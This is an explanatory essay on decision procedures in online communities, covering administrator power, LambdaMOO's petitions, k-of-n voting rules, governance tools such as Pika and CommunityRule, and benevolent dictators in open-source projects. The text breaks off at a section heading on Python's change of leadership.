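# How Online Communities Decide: Single Leaders, Consensus, Votes and Juries

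## Why communities need a decision procedure, and what one contains

An online community is a group of people who meet regularly in a shared space on the internet, such as a forum, a chat server, a wiki or a software project. It has to settle what members may post, who enforces the rules and how the rules change. A decision procedure is the series of steps that determines whether a proposal, a specific action someone puts forward, passes or fails. The volunteers who produce the Debian operating system have a written constitution and elect their leader. Most communities have neither, and one person or a few people decide.

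A chat community of 200 members, on a service such as Discord or Slack where conversation is split into named channels, might face four questions in one month. Someone wants to rename the #news channel #announcements. Readers disagree about whether a member's sarcastic reply breaks the rule against personal attacks and must be removed. A moderator is leaving, and somebody nominates a replacement. A group of regulars wants to change the rules so that members may advertise their own work on Fridays.

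A community doesn't need a decision procedure while its members agree. Disagreements cause trouble, and much more of it when members also disagree about who gets to decide, because then they have nothing to fall back on. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar, writes in *How to Build Governable Spaces for Online Communities* (2024) that he kept hearing the same story about the mutual-aid groups of the early Covid-19 pandemic. Once the first excitement wore off or donations fell, disagreements broke up most of them. This evidence is anecdotal, and a group that is losing money and enthusiasm may well break up whatever its bylaws. Still, his earlier essay, *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), makes a fair comparison between online groups and his mother's garden club. The club has eight pages of bylaws where members can look up what to do next when they fall out, and few online groups have anything similar.

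### The default: administrators with permissions

On most platforms, the software determines who decides before the members have discussed it, because it gives each user a role with set permissions. An ordinary member of the 200 can post and react to posts. A moderator can also delete other people's posts and ban their authors. An administrator can do all of that and rename channels, rewrite the rules and appoint moderators. Whoever has the relevant permission therefore decides each of the four questions, and this is usually the founder or someone the founder picked.

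This is still normal. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) reports that most communities on Reddit, Discord, Facebook and similar platforms lack procedural checks on their moderators' power. Most open-source software projects start out the same way, under their founders. Some communities do elect their moderators, and *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of communities that commission digital art, reports that the most common way to hand rulings to ordinary members is some form of jury. But a community that wants a jury or an election usually has to build it by hand. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) points out that most community platforms do not offer juries or term limits.

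*PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020), a paper about software that runs procedures automatically, traces the administrator's authority to early communities' need for somebody with the technical skill to own and run the server. *Governable Spaces* (Schneider, 2024) gives the fullest history. The bulletin board systems of the late 1970s and 1980s typically ran on a computer in someone's home, and other users dialled in by telephone. The owner, or "sysop", could unplug the machine at any moment and could face legal consequences for what the guests posted, so it made sense for the owner to make the final decisions. The operating systems underneath also gave full control to a single account, called "root", and every user's permissions came from it.

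Schneider argues that founders have kept their powers although most of the reasons for them have gone. A Facebook group does not run on a computer in its founder's house, and since 1996 American law has shielded platforms from most liability for what their users post. Yet whoever starts a group still rules it and names the successors, and members who dislike the result can complain or leave. He calls this pattern "implicit feudalism". It is feudal because each community has an absolute ruler, and implicit because no platform advertises it and it results from what the software leaves out. He thinks it persists partly because of habit and partly because of money. Platforms depend on unpaid moderators. America Online once compensated its volunteers with cheaper access, which drew the attention of the US Department of Labor, and platforms have since avoided such payments and offered unchecked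 power instead. This last point is an inference from who benefits. A company might equally keep the old design because it is simple to build and users already understand it.

Schneider also distinguishes two kinds of voice. Members have plenty of "affective" voice, which lets them complain loudly and together, but they lack "effective" voice, the power to bring about a binding result whether or not the administrator likes it. He considers leaving their strongest means of applying pressure.

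The Reddit data only partly fit Schneider's account. Smith and Hill followed 316 subreddits (Reddit's self-contained communities) that had been through a public conflict involving moderators, using data from September 2020 to May 2022. They counted hostile mentions of moderators, tracked how many active users stopped posting, and looked for changes to the rules or the moderation team. Changes were associated with complaints but hardly with departures, and the result for departures varied with the definition of an active user. Complaining may therefore achieve more than Schneider suggests, although moderators were always free to ignore it. But the study measured complaints and changes over the same periods of about five weeks, so some complaints may have been reactions to a change rather than its cause.

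Volunteers with clear authority, however, decide quickly and take up little of the community's time. A moderator can read the sarcastic post, check the rule and decide in five minutes. If each of the 200 members spends five minutes reading and voting, the community has spent nearly seventeen hours on one post. Schneider himself grants that feudal practices may be sensible and efficient, especially early in a community's life, and Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, agree that a single leader probably suits a young project. They also cite findings that the most successful self-hosted game communities were those that gave their administrators even more power, and that a third of policy proposals on Wikipedia, where any editor can take part in making policy, are abandoned.

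Neither finding is decisive, because successful game servers may add administrative powers as a result of growth, and dropping a weak proposal can be the right outcome. But the reply holds for frequent, small decisions that are easy to undo. It is weaker for choosing a new moderator or changing the rules, where the people deciding are also deciding about their own power. Schneider wants communities to have many forms of governance to choose from, and doesn't ask for democracy to be compulsory.

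### Permissions and procedures

To choose among forms of decision-making, a community has to think about procedures as well as permissions. When an action is governed by a permission, the software looks up the user's role and immediately allows or refuses the action. A procedure is a way of deciding whether the action happens, which may take days and involve people other than the user who asked. Zhang and colleagues built their system on this distinction.

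If permissions control a channel's name, an administrator can change it to #announcements directly, while a member can only ask. A procedure might instead let anyone propose the name and require three randomly chosen members to approve it. The administrator's rank then affects the result only if the procedure gives it weight. A permission is the shortest possible procedure, in which the proposer decides alone and the action happens immediately. A community can keep permissions for some actions and use longer procedures for others, but this is hard to see when the settings page only offers a way to assign roles.

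### The parts of a procedure

The rule "we vote on it" leaves out most of a decision procedure. Members still do not know who may vote, how long voting lasts, how many votes are enough, or what happens if only six people vote. A complete procedure has seven parts.

The *proposal* is a specific action, worded precisely enough that everyone would agree afterwards whether it had happened. "Allow members to advertise their own work on Fridays" is a proposal, but "do something about self-promotion" is too vague to be one. The *deciders* are the people whose input counts, such as one person, a jury, a board or all members. The *input collected* is what each of them gives, such as a yes or no, a ranking of options, an objection or a written opinion. The *passing rule* turns that input into a result. It may include a threshold (the number or share of votes in favour that a proposal needs) and a quorum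 (the minimum participation for the result to count). The *time limit* is when input closes. The *default outcome* is what happens if the procedure has reached no decision by then. *Execution* is carrying out the result, such as deleting a post, whether a person or a program does it.

The 200-member community could fill in the parts this way. The rules for the channel and the moderator, and the two-thirds vote on amendments, follow examples by Zhang and colleagues. The other entries are illustrative.

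| Part | Rename the channel | Remove the post | Appoint the moderator | Amend the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | Three random members | One moderator | Existing moderators | All 200 members |
| Input collected | Yes or no | A ruling | A veto, or silence | Yes or no |
| Passing rule | Two yes votes | The moderator rules for removal | No veto | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Time limit | Two days | One day | Two days | One week |
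| Default outcome | Old name stays | Post stays | Nominee gets the role | Old rules stay |
| Execution | Software changes the name | Moderator deletes the post | Administrator assigns the role | Administrator edits the rules |

The default outcome is the part of a decision procedure that communities most easily forget, and it can matter as much as the vote. The proposals to rename the channel and appoint a moderator both have a two-day limit. If nobody logs in over a holiday weekend, the rename fails by default, but the new moderator takes the role without anyone's active approval.

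Pika, a tool that lets people without programming skills write procedures, divides a procedure into a core mechanism and the settings that adjust it. Zhang and colleagues stress that a procedure should also specify who can override or veto a result. Anyone with that power is also a decision-maker, even if what they do isn't called voting.

### LambdaMOO changes its procedure

LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis opened at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990, was an early online community that tried to move from permissions to procedures. Its members and researchers recorded the attempt in unusual detail. Visitors typed commands to move through the rooms of a large house, talk, and build new rooms and objects. Administrators, known as wizards, set the rules of conduct, settled quarrels and in extreme cases destroyed characters. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin describes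 them as benevolent dictators in *Virtual(ly) Law* (1996).

By the end of 1992 more than 800 people a week were connecting, and the wizards could not keep up. Curtis announced that they would give up discipline and arbitration and work only as technicians, but he did not provide anyone to take over those decisions. In March 1993 a character called Mr. Bungle used a program to force sexually violent descriptions on others in a public room. *help manners* (Stivale, 1997) recounts that members met and expressed their outrage but had no way to reach a decision. One wizard, acting alone and reluctantly, expelled the character.

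Curtis then introduced petitions and ballots by decree, which a few members thought was a poor start for a democracy. Any member who met minimal criteria could write a petition. Once it had ten signatures, it went to a wizard for vetting. The wizard checked that it was a proper subject for a petition, precise enough to implement, technically feasible, safe for the system and unlikely to break real-world law, and was supposed to ignore its merits. The petition then needed further signatures, equal to 5% of the average number of votes on past ballots, or it expired. Petitions that got enough signatures went to a two-week vote of the members and passed if yes votes outnumbered no votes by two to one. Members could change their votes during that time but could not see the running tally, which made strategic voting harder. By February 1996 members had approved 44 ballots. They had also used a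 ballot to set up a system in which volunteer arbitrators heard disputes between members.

All the parts of a procedure were in place, but the wizards still carried out the decisions. Turning a petition into code meant interpreting it, as Mnookin notes, so the people who were supposed only to implement the members' will also shaped it. In May 1996 the wizards took back their old authority. They kept the petitions but reserved the right to veto any clause of a ballot that had passed. Their announcement, which Stivale reprints, explained that there was no clear line between technical and social decisions, and that members harassed them each time they failed to find one. It added that someone had to answer for a machine at a real site under real laws. The wizards gave members full power over one decision, whether to close LambdaMOO for good. Closing it took only a simple majority, with a tie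 counting as yes, while changing a rule took a two-to-one vote.

Schneider treats this retreat as a formative moment of implicit feudalism, since the people who controlled the hardware prevailed. But control of the hardware is only part of the explanation, because the blurred line and the harassment would have arisen on a rented platform too. Zhang and colleagues describe communities that run votes by hand, where members put the same pressure on the people who are only meant to carry out the results.

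### How to judge a procedure

Whether petitions were a better way to govern LambdaMOO than rule by its wizards depends on what a decision procedure is for. Five standards cover most of what people want from a procedure, and no procedure does best on all five.

*Accuracy* applies where there is a right answer. If the community has a rule against personal attacks, in clear cases the disputed post either breaks it or doesn't, and a procedure that gets this wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss. In borderline cases, members may be arguing about what the rule ought to mean, and accuracy is a less useful standard.

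*Fit with members' wishes* is the standard for decisions with no right answer, such as whether to name a channel #announcements. The best outcome is what the 200 members would choose if all of them took part, so a procedure does badly if it lets the dozen who happen to be online choose something else. Both standards apply to appointing a moderator, since it depends on whether the nominee will do the job well, a question of fact that nobody can answer yet, and on whether members want this person in charge, which is a matter of preference.

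The *time* a procedure takes includes the hours of everyone involved, and it can make people abandon a procedure that otherwise works well. MediaMOO, a similar text-based world for media researchers at MIT, created a council in 1993 to advise its administrator on admissions and other matters. The council dissolved itself less than a year later. Stivale reports that its members found the deliberation too burdensome for a vague and purely advisory role, and the administrator went back to ruling alone.

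*Acceptance by the losers* means that the losing side treats the matter as settled, even if they still think the result is wrong. In 1994, a dispute on LambdaMOO ended with a character called SamIAm being suspended for six months. By Stivale's account, the mediator kept the complainants anonymous and never published the charges. Stivale discloses that he knew the accused, and one of the wizards later denied that the proceedings had been secret. Who is right hardly matters for this standard, because members were still fighting about the verdict two years later. Without published charges, nobody outside the case could check it.

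*Resistance to abuse* concerns what happens when someone sets out to exploit the procedure. To guard against bias, LambdaMOO barred arbitrators from hearing a case if they had ever been in a dispute with one of the parties. In early 1995 a character called Tchinek filed a dispute against every arbitrator and quickly withdrew them all, which left no one eligible to judge Tchinek. The wizards patched the loophole and found arbitrators for the two disputes then pending, against Tchinek and SamIAm. Both arbitrators independently concluded that the community should repair the system and not punish Tchinek.

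## Writing any procedure in one common form

The seven parts describe a procedure fully but don't make two procedures easy to compare. For a yes-or-no decision, a community can write most of the procedure as six short fields: how it chooses the deciders, how many there are (*n*), how many yes votes the proposal needs (*k*), who can block it, when voting ends, and what happens by default. "Two of three" means a proposal passes if at least two of the three deciders vote yes.

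Here are six common procedures, filled in for the chat community of 200 members.

| Procedure | Source of deciders | *n* | *k* | Who can block | Voting ends | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decider | Founder, or the founder's pick | 1 | 1 | The decider | When the decider rules | Fails |
| Simple majority | Whole membership | 200 | 101 | Any 100 members | After a week | Fails |
| Two-thirds supermajority | Whole membership | 200 | 134 | Any 67 members | After a week | Fails |
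| Unanimity | Whole membership | 200 | 200 | Any member | After a week | Fails |
| Elected board | Election | 5 | 3 | Any 3 board members | After a week | Fails |
| Random jury | Random draw | 3 | 2 | Any 2 jurors | After two days | Fails |

The jury is the earlier channel-renaming example from Zhang and colleagues. For votes of the whole membership, the thresholds in the table are based on all 200 members. Many communities count only the votes cast, so nobody knows *k* until voting ends. If 90 people vote, a two-thirds threshold requires 60 yes votes.

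In these six cases, *n* − *k* + 1 deciders can block a decision by refusing, because too few are then left to reach *k*. Raising the threshold therefore lets smaller groups block, down to a single person under unanimity.

Other blocks don't follow from the numbers, so a community has to write them down separately. Apache DB Project's *Decision Making*, the rules of a group of database software projects, requires at least three binding yes votes and no binding veto for what it calls consensus approval. A veto needs an explanation, and nobody can overrule it. Neither "3 of 12" nor "12 of 12" describes this rule, because with twelve binding voters, three yes votes pass a proposal if the other nine people stay silent, but one explained veto blocks it even if the other eleven vote yes.

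The default matters whenever people stay silent. If all five board members vote, "passes with three yes votes" and "passes unless three object" give the same result. But if only two members vote, and both vote yes, the proposal fails under the first rule and passes under the second. The moderator appointment in the earlier table is an extreme case, where *k* is zero and any existing moderator can block.

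Someone can also attack a procedure through the choice of deciders. For example, Tchinek disqualified every arbitrator on LambdaMOO, which reduced *n* to zero and made the threshold irrelevant.

### Rules as sets of yes-voters

So many procedures fit the same few fields for a mathematical reason. Suppose three jurors, Ana, Ben and Cleo, vote on a proposal. There are eight possible sets of yes-voters, from nobody to all three. A voting rule is a list that marks each set "pass" or "fail". The two-of-three rule passes the three pairs and the full trio, and fails the other four sets.

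Write *S* for the set of people who vote yes, and |*S*| for how many they are. Three kinds of rule are then easy to define:

- Under a dictator *d*, a proposal passes exactly when *d* is in *S*.
- A person *b* is a blocker if no set without *b* passes.
- Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a proposal passes exactly when |*S*| ≥ *k*.

Every dictator is a blocker, but the reverse is not true. On a five-member board that decides by majority but requires the chair's agreement, a proposal passes when |*S*| ≥ 3 and the chair is in *S*. The chair can block any proposal but needs two colleagues to pass one. Under unanimity, every decider is a blocker.

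All these rules are *monotone*, meaning an added yes vote never turns a pass into a fail. If a monotone rule also fails a proposal that nobody supports and passes one that everybody supports, game theorists call it a *simple game*. Monotonicity is a mild requirement, since without it a supporter might have to vote no to help a proposal.

If a community also wants to treat all its deciders alike, only the number of yes votes can matter, not who cast them. By monotonicity, if some number of yes votes is enough, any larger number is enough too. Every monotone rule that treats deciders alike is therefore a *k*-of-*n* rule, where *k* is the smallest number of yes votes that is enough.

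Five people can form 32 sets of yes-voters, which allows 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. Only 7,579 of them are simple games, and only five of those treat everyone alike. These five rules require one, two, three, four or five yes votes. So when a community with five equal deciders designs a procedure, its only choice about counting yes votes is how many to require.

A community that wants to treat people differently can join simple rules with "and" or "or", and the result stays monotone. LambdaMOO's petitions needed enough signatures *and* a wizard's approval *and* a two-to-one vote. Written rules often leave unclear which word is meant. Enfascination's *When policies are written by humans*, a blog post by a researcher who studies communities' rules, gives one list where all the conditions must hold and another where any one is enough, and points out how easily readers miss the difference.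 If a rule reads "Moderators need: a year's membership, two nominations, administrator approval", a member with only the two nominations may believe they qualify.

### A jury between one decider and a full vote

A random jury adds a step because the software draws the jurors before they vote. It can pick three people from 200 in 1,313,400 ways. The three it picks decide by a two-of-three rule, and the other 197 members have no vote. Each possible jury therefore defines a simple game, and the jury procedure is a lottery over these games.

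A community can move from rule by one person to a vote of all its members by changing the size of the jury, as long as it adjusts *k* to match. With a jury of one, the member drawn is a dictator for that proposal. With a jury of 200, the draw picks everybody, so the procedure is a full vote with no randomness.

If 120 of the 200 members favour a proposal, a jury of one passes it 60% of the time, a jury of three needing two yes votes passes it about 65% of the time, and a jury of all 200 needing 101 yes votes always passes it. These figures assume that people vote the same way on a small jury as they would among 200 voters. That may well be false, since a juror with one of three votes has more reason to read the case.

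A randomly chosen dictator is also very different from a founder, although both decide "1 of 1". A founder decides every proposal, whereas each member has a one in 200 chance of being the random dictator, and somebody else will probably decide the next proposal. Because *n* and *k* are the same in both cases, the form needs a separate field for how the community chooses its deciders.

### How Pika divides a procedure

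*Pika* (Wang, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar reduction in working software. It builds on the observation that online communities' many procedures reduce to a limited set of core mechanisms, which it calls base procedures. Someone who wants to regulate channel renaming first picks a base procedure, such as a jury, and can then customise it in three ways.

*Settings* are the numbers and choices that the base procedure needs. For a jury, they include the number of jurors (*n*) and the threshold (*k*). *Decorators*, a term from the programming language Python, adjust how the procedure runs. They can remind people who haven't voted, limit the time for voting, delay the count or require every eligible person to vote. *Executions* are actions that follow the result, in addition to the action the community was deciding on. For example, after the jury approves a new name, the software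 might post the number of yes votes in the channel.

The base procedures in Pika's library include a jury, consensus voting and a benevolent dictator. They also include ranked voting, quadratic voting and liquid democracy, which need more than a yes or no from equal voters. In ranked voting, people put several options in order. In quadratic voting, each extra vote for the same option uses more of a voter's credits than the last. In liquid democracy, members can pass their vote to someone else.

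Wang and colleagues define a decorator as something that doesn't interfere with how the base procedure determines the result. Reminders fit that definition, even if they change who turns up. The decorator that requires every eligible voter to vote doesn't fit it well, because it works as a quorum of 100%. If two of three jurors vote yes and the third is on holiday, a proposal that would otherwise pass stalls. In the common form, this requirement belongs with the fields that decide the outcome, and a community looking for what might change its results should check the decorators as well as the settings.

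Wang and colleagues kept overlapping base procedures in the library, rather than making it as small as possible, so that people could choose ones they already knew. For example, they note that a majority vote with its threshold set near 100% effectively becomes consensus voting.

That holds only if consensus means something close to unanimity. With a threshold of 99%, a proposal before 200 members needs 198 yes votes, so three people who don't vote can sink it. If consensus means that nobody sustains an objection, those three can stand aside and the proposal passes. Concord, another governance tool, avoids the problem. Its *How to Add a Condition* includes code that lets each person support a proposal, support it with reservations, stand aside or block it. The code also includes a minimum duration and an optional strict mode. Consensus can therefore be written as a set of fields, but they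 must allow at least one answer between yes and no.

### Testing the form on CommunityRule's templates

CommunityRule is a web app for drafting a community's rules. MEDLab, Nathan Schneider's research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, designed it without *k*-of-*n* rules in mind, which makes it a fair test. MEDLab's *Community Rules*, a booklet that accompanies the app, offers nine templates, which it describes as provisional. *OSH communities & governance*, a course page on open science hardware, reproduces eight of them, which reduce to *k*-of-*n* rules as follows.

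| Template | Deciders | Rule for passing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | One leader | 1 of 1 | Handover to a wider group |
| Self-appointed board | People the board picks | Majority of the board | None |
| Elected board | People the members elect | Majority of the board | The election itself |
| Jury | Random members | All jurors agree | Signatures to start; jurors may revise the proposal |
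| Petition | All participants | Majority in favour | Signatures to start |
| Consensus | All participants | No serious objection | Who judges "serious" |
| Do-ocracy | Whoever does the work | 1 of 1 | How others can stop it |
| Circles | Members of one circle | No serious objection | Which circle handles what |

Voting rules fit the common form easily. In one version of MEDLab's *Elected board*, a proposal needs approval from at least 51% of a five-member board, which means three votes. The Briar Project, which makes a messaging app, has the same 51% rule in its *Governance*, for a board of up to five that chooses its own successors. The two kinds of board differ only in who picks the members, and a jury of five could use the same numbers. If one seat on a full board falls empty, a proposal still needs three votes, now out of four. In groups of up to 50 people, 51% requires the same number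 of votes as a bare majority, but in larger groups it can require more. Among 200 members, 51% is 102 votes and a bare majority is 101.

Writing out the fields also reveals details that are hard to see in prose. Under MEDLab's *Benevolent dictator* template, the leader invites members to join a board. Once the board has five members, including the leader, it takes control by unanimously adopting a new rule. In the common form, this is a five-of-five vote that includes the leader. The leader can therefore block the handover forever, even though the template reads like a timetable for giving up power. Until the handover, the leader can also change the structure at will.

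MEDLab's *Do-ocracy* template lets members decide how to do the work they take on. Anyone with a serious ethical or moral concern can propose to prohibit something, and the prohibition passes if two-thirds of those voting within a week support it. If 90 members vote and 55 want to stop a project, it goes ahead. The template doesn't provide for pausing the work when someone raises a serious concern.

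In the petition template, a proposal that has enough signatures goes to a referendum and passes if "a majority of participants" vote for it in time. "Participants" could mean all members or only those who took part in the referendum. In a community of 200 members where 90 took part, the proposal needs 101 yes votes under the first reading and 46 under the second. A community that adopts the wording unchanged may not notice the ambiguity until its first close result.

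The same name can also cover different rules. In one version of MEDLab's *Consensus* template, all members must agree to a decision, while MEDLab's *Consensus* (2021) requires only that no serious objections remain. Jury rules vary even more. The jury in the table must be unanimous, so one juror can block a decision. In MEDLab's *Jury*, which deals with complaints about members, four of five jurors are enough, but changing the rules takes a unanimous special jury. Schneider's *Jury Constitution* (2026) uses simple majorities on juries of five to eleven members, with the size depending on the importance of the decision, and requires eight of eleven jurors to amend the constitution.

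Circles fit the form least well. Each circle is a small group with its own area of responsibility, and it adopts a proposal if no one raises a serious objection. The form can easily record that rule, but none of its six fields can record how the circles' representatives meet in a council to settle which circle is responsible for what. The form describes how a group decides on a proposal it has received. Which group should receive a proposal is a matter of structure, and MEDLab (2022) acknowledged that CommunityRule itself mixed structure and procedure without clearly distinguishing them.

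### What the fields leave out

A simple game starts from the final set of yes-voters and leaves out how people made up their minds. Two juries with the same two-of-three rule can reach opposite results because only one of them talked before voting. Discussion may also change the proposal. In a consensus process published by MEDLab, members discuss a standard proposal for at least seven days, and the proposer may rewrite it in response to their concerns. These effects limit what the form can predict, but they don't make it wrong, since the final version still has to pass or fail by some rule.

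Judgement by a closer is a more serious difficulty, because the result then depends on something other than who said yes, which a list of passing and failing sets cannot capture. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, consensus does not require unanimity and is not the result of a vote. OVAL Community's *Consensus Building*, the guidelines of a group that maintains a language for describing computer security flaws, makes supervisors responsible for judging whether any serious objection remains unaddressed. In a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standards group, the chair determines whether there is consensus, and no particular number of votes establishes or blocks it. Two discussions could each end with eight people for and two against, yet one proposal could pass and the other fail because the objections to it were better.

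An entry for a closer would be better if it named the closer as the decider and added what they must take into account and who can review the result. Writing only "1 of 1" would usefully warn readers that the closer holds the power, but it would also equate a W3C chair, whose decision participants can formally object to, with a founder who rules as they please.

Closing a vote early can make the order of votes matter, unless the remaining votes can't change the result. A jury of three can stop after two yes votes or two no votes, provided that jurors may not change their votes. (LambdaMOO's voters could change theirs throughout the two weeks, so closing a ballot early would have denied them that chance.) One of the sample programs in PolicyKit's *Policy Examples* renames a Slack channel after a single yes vote and rejects the name after a single no. If Ana votes yes and Ben votes no, the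 result depends on who votes first. If a delay is added so that the program counts only after both have voted, it renames the channel in either case, because it checks for yes votes before no votes. The delay therefore reverses the result when Ben votes first, even though Pika classes a delay as a decorator.

Some of the people who tried Pika wanted a procedure in which a dictator could override a consensus decision. Wang and colleagues report that it was unclear whether this called for a new base procedure, mixing dictatorship with consensus, or a decorator that gave certain people more voting weight. By their own definition it can't be a decorator, since it changes how the procedure determines the result. But the label matters less than which way the override works:

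- If the leader can push through what the group rejects, a proposal passes when the leader says yes *or* the group reaches consensus.
- If the leader can only stop what the group accepts, it passes when the leader says yes *and* the group reaches consensus.
- If the leader can do both, the leader's word settles the matter whenever the leader speaks. The group decides only when the leader stays silent, so its consensus has become the default outcome of a single-decider procedure.

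The rule "the founder may override consensus" could mean any of these, and they give the founder very different amounts of power.

### Few forms or familiar names

Communities have some reason to drop the names and publish only the fields. The names are unstable, as the consensus and jury templates show, and they change for reasons unrelated to the rule. The current CommunityRule home page lists the former circles template as "consensus clusters". The names also group different kinds of things together. CommunityRule (2026) lists "do-ocracy" and "supermajority" side by side as patterns for making decisions, although "do-ocracy" is mainly about who decides and "supermajority" is a value of *k*.

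Wang and colleagues keep familiar names so that people can pick a procedure they know without studying how it differs in theory from similar ones. Similarly, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Using the Governance Templates* offers the open-source projects that the foundation hosts three popular patterns to copy and modify. A good name also carries expectations that numbers can't. Members who are told "We decide by consensus" know they should listen to objections and adapt the proposal, while those told "200 of 200" learn only that each of them can stop it.

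Little direct evidence shows which approach people understand better. Pika's evaluation compared its forms with writing code, so it can't show whether the familiar names helped. CommunityRule's experience suggests that names alone are not enough. MEDLab's *What Should an Interface for Designing Governance Do?* reports that many users seemed to have trouble understanding its named modules, finding the right ones and customising them. The redesign described in MEDLab's *CommunityRule Refactor Now Online* (2022) then encouraged people to write their own modules by default. That suits a group with unusual needs, but it probably makes rules harder to compare across communities. Schneider's 2026 experiment goes further and leaves the rules in prose for a language model to interpret, though the prose still has to give the jury sizes and thresholds.

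Most communities would do well to keep the name and write the fields underneath it. Under "consensus", the 200 members might write that everyone may respond, no minimum number of supporters is needed, any member can block by giving a reason, discussion lasts seven days, and the proposal passes if nobody blocks it. Newcomers learn from the name how to behave, and everyone can see from the fields what happens if only six people turn up. Writing the fields out also shows what is missing, which in this case is who decides whether a reason for blocking is good enough.

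## Letting one person decide

Writing "1 of 1" for a single decider shows who has the last word, but not how often that person uses it. In established open-source projects, where anyone may read, copy and change the program's code, leaders with authority over everything usually decide rather little. *Benevolent Dictators*, part of *Producing Open Source Software*, a handbook for people who run such projects, suggests "community-approved arbitrator" as a better name for the role. A good leader joins discussions as an ordinary developer, often defers to whoever knows the area best, and rules only when the group clearly can't agree and most members want somebody to end the argument. Leaders hold back because nobody knows every part of a large program, and because good developers leave projects where they have no influence.

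The usual name for the role, "benevolent dictator for life" or BDFL, started as a joke. In April 1995 a small group met to set up an organisation to look after Python, Guido van Rossum's programming language. Everyone present received a title beginning with "First Interim". Van Rossum's was "First Interim Benevolent Dictator for Life", according to the meeting notes reproduced in *Origin of BDFL* (van Rossum, 2008). Other projects took up the name without "First Interim".

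The leader of a large project needs trusted deputies. Only Linus Torvalds can merge changes into the main copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. But *How the development process works*, part of the kernel's documentation, reports that he personally picked only 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one older release, or about 1%. The rest came through maintainers, who are each responsible for one part of the kernel, such as networking. They collect changes in their own copies and ask Torvalds to pull them into his. He sometimes looks closely at the changes, but he generally trusts the maintainers, who in turn trust the people who send changes to them. So maintainers make the decision for most contributors, and Torvalds mainly decides whose judgement to rely on.

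### What to settle in advance

A community that wants a single leader has six choices to make. The middle column below shows what typically happens if nobody makes them. The right-hand column gives example rules for the chat community of 200 members.

| Setting | If nobody chooses | One possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The founder leads | Members confirm the leader by majority vote |
| Term | Until the leader quits | One year, renewable |
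| Scope | Everything | Disputes the moderators can't settle |
| Delegation | As the leader likes | A named deputy for each area |
| Recall and overruling | Members complain or leave | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Succession | The leader picks someone, or nobody does | A deputy acts for 30 days, then members vote |

*Producing Open Source Software* recommends having a single leader only if everyone finds it obvious who that should be. Otherwise, the group should decide together. The leader needs to recognise good design, but doesn't have to be the best programmer. They also need to admit mistakes and hold back early in a discussion so that others feel free to disagree.

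Overruling cancels one decision and keeps the leader, whereas recall removes the leader. Members who can only recall must choose between accepting a bad ruling and dismissing someone who is otherwise doing well, and they will usually accept the ruling. Recall also depends on the other settings. If a dismissed leader may still name the successor, members could end up with the leader's closest ally. If only the founder's account can remove administrators, the founder can ignore a successful recall vote.

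Succession rules can fail when they rely on the departing leader to choose a replacement. MEDLab's benevolent dictator template lets a leader who is "unable or unwilling" to continue appoint a new one. A leader who has died or lost access to the account can't do that, and the template names nobody else to do it.

Writing down a community's rules helps even if they leave the leader with all the power, Schneider argues in University of Colorado Boulder's *How's That Open Source Governance Working for You?*. He was running CommunityRule as a dictatorship himself at the time. When nobody states who is in charge, he says, newcomers struggle to find out, and an outside company can steer the project by keeping the right person happy.

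### Acting first and answering for it later

A community can let a moderator decide alone and use a second procedure to review contested decisions. The moderator deletes the sarcastic post at once, and its author can appeal. Suppose a moderator rules on 100 posts a month at five minutes each, and authors appeal five of the rulings to three reviewers, who each spend five minutes per case. This takes under ten hours a month in total, compared with nearly 1,700 if all 200 members spent five minutes voting on each post.

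Letting one moderator decide saves work only if most decisions go unchallenged. A low appeal rate can mean that members accept the decisions, but it can also mean that they never learned why their posts disappeared, or that they see no point in appealing to the moderator's friends. A community can reduce both risks by giving a reason with each removal and keeping the original moderator off the review. It also has to decide whether a removal or ban stays in force during the appeal. Hiding a post for two days does little harm, but a member appealing a week's ban may serve all of it before winning.

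In a "do-ocracy", whoever does the work decides how to do it. *Consensus-based Democracy*, in *Producing Open Source Software*, describes the same practice without using the name. A developer who finds a bug fixes it, and everyone else's silence counts as consent. If someone objects, the group discusses the change as if it hadn't been made yet. This works because version control, the software that stores a project's successive versions, makes most changes easy to undo.

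Undoing a change becomes harder once other people have built on it. People are also slightly more reluctant to reverse something than to prevent it, so a headstrong member gains an advantage by acting first. The handbook recommends complaining and holding that member to a stricter standard until things improve. Do-ocracy works better for changes that are easy to undo, such as a new welcome page, than for a statement to the press. It also favours members with time to spare, who may not have the best judgement.

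### Whether members can really leave

The main argument for trusting a leader with this much power is that followers can leave and take the project with them. Under an open-source licence, anyone may copy the code and start a competing project, known as a fork. A fork usually hurts both sides, so a leader who expects one will compromise first. *Social and Political Infrastructure*, in *Producing Open Source Software*, compares such a leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the entire territory and move to the copy, and concludes that free software has no true dictators. The Linux developer Ted Ts'o makes a similar point in *On the benevolent dictator model* (2007) and adds that nobody has a right to be a member of a project.

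According to the handbook, forks are very rare because leaders give way in time. But forks would be just as rare if they were too difficult or damaging for anyone to threaten seriously, so their rarity doesn't show that leaders give way.

How hard it is to leave and start a separate version of a project or community depends on what people have to copy. Copying code takes minutes, but the people who maintain it don't come with the copy. About 2,000 developers are involved in the Linux kernel over a year, according to its documentation. Members of a chat community can also open a new server in minutes, but it starts empty, without the old conversations or the name and address that newcomers look for, all of which the founder controls.

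Members also have to move together. Suppose 120 of the 200 members are unhappy, and each would leave if at least 80 others did. If they all expect the rest to leave, all 120 do. If each expects only 20 others to leave, nobody does, and the founder keeps the community even though most members would rather be elsewhere. Developers who dislike how a project is run must likewise switch to another copy together for control of the main repository to be "irrelevant", as the handbook calls it. On Reddit, where people can't take a community's name or audience with them, Smith and Hill found that changes in moderation had little connection with departures.

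Members' threat to leave is a reasonable check on the leader of a software project with several capable maintainers, but a weak check on the owner of a popular forum. A community can strengthen this check by letting members download the archive and having a separate body own the community's name. Leaders can leave too, and some have forked their own projects when the majority wanted a different direction.

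### How Python replaced its leader

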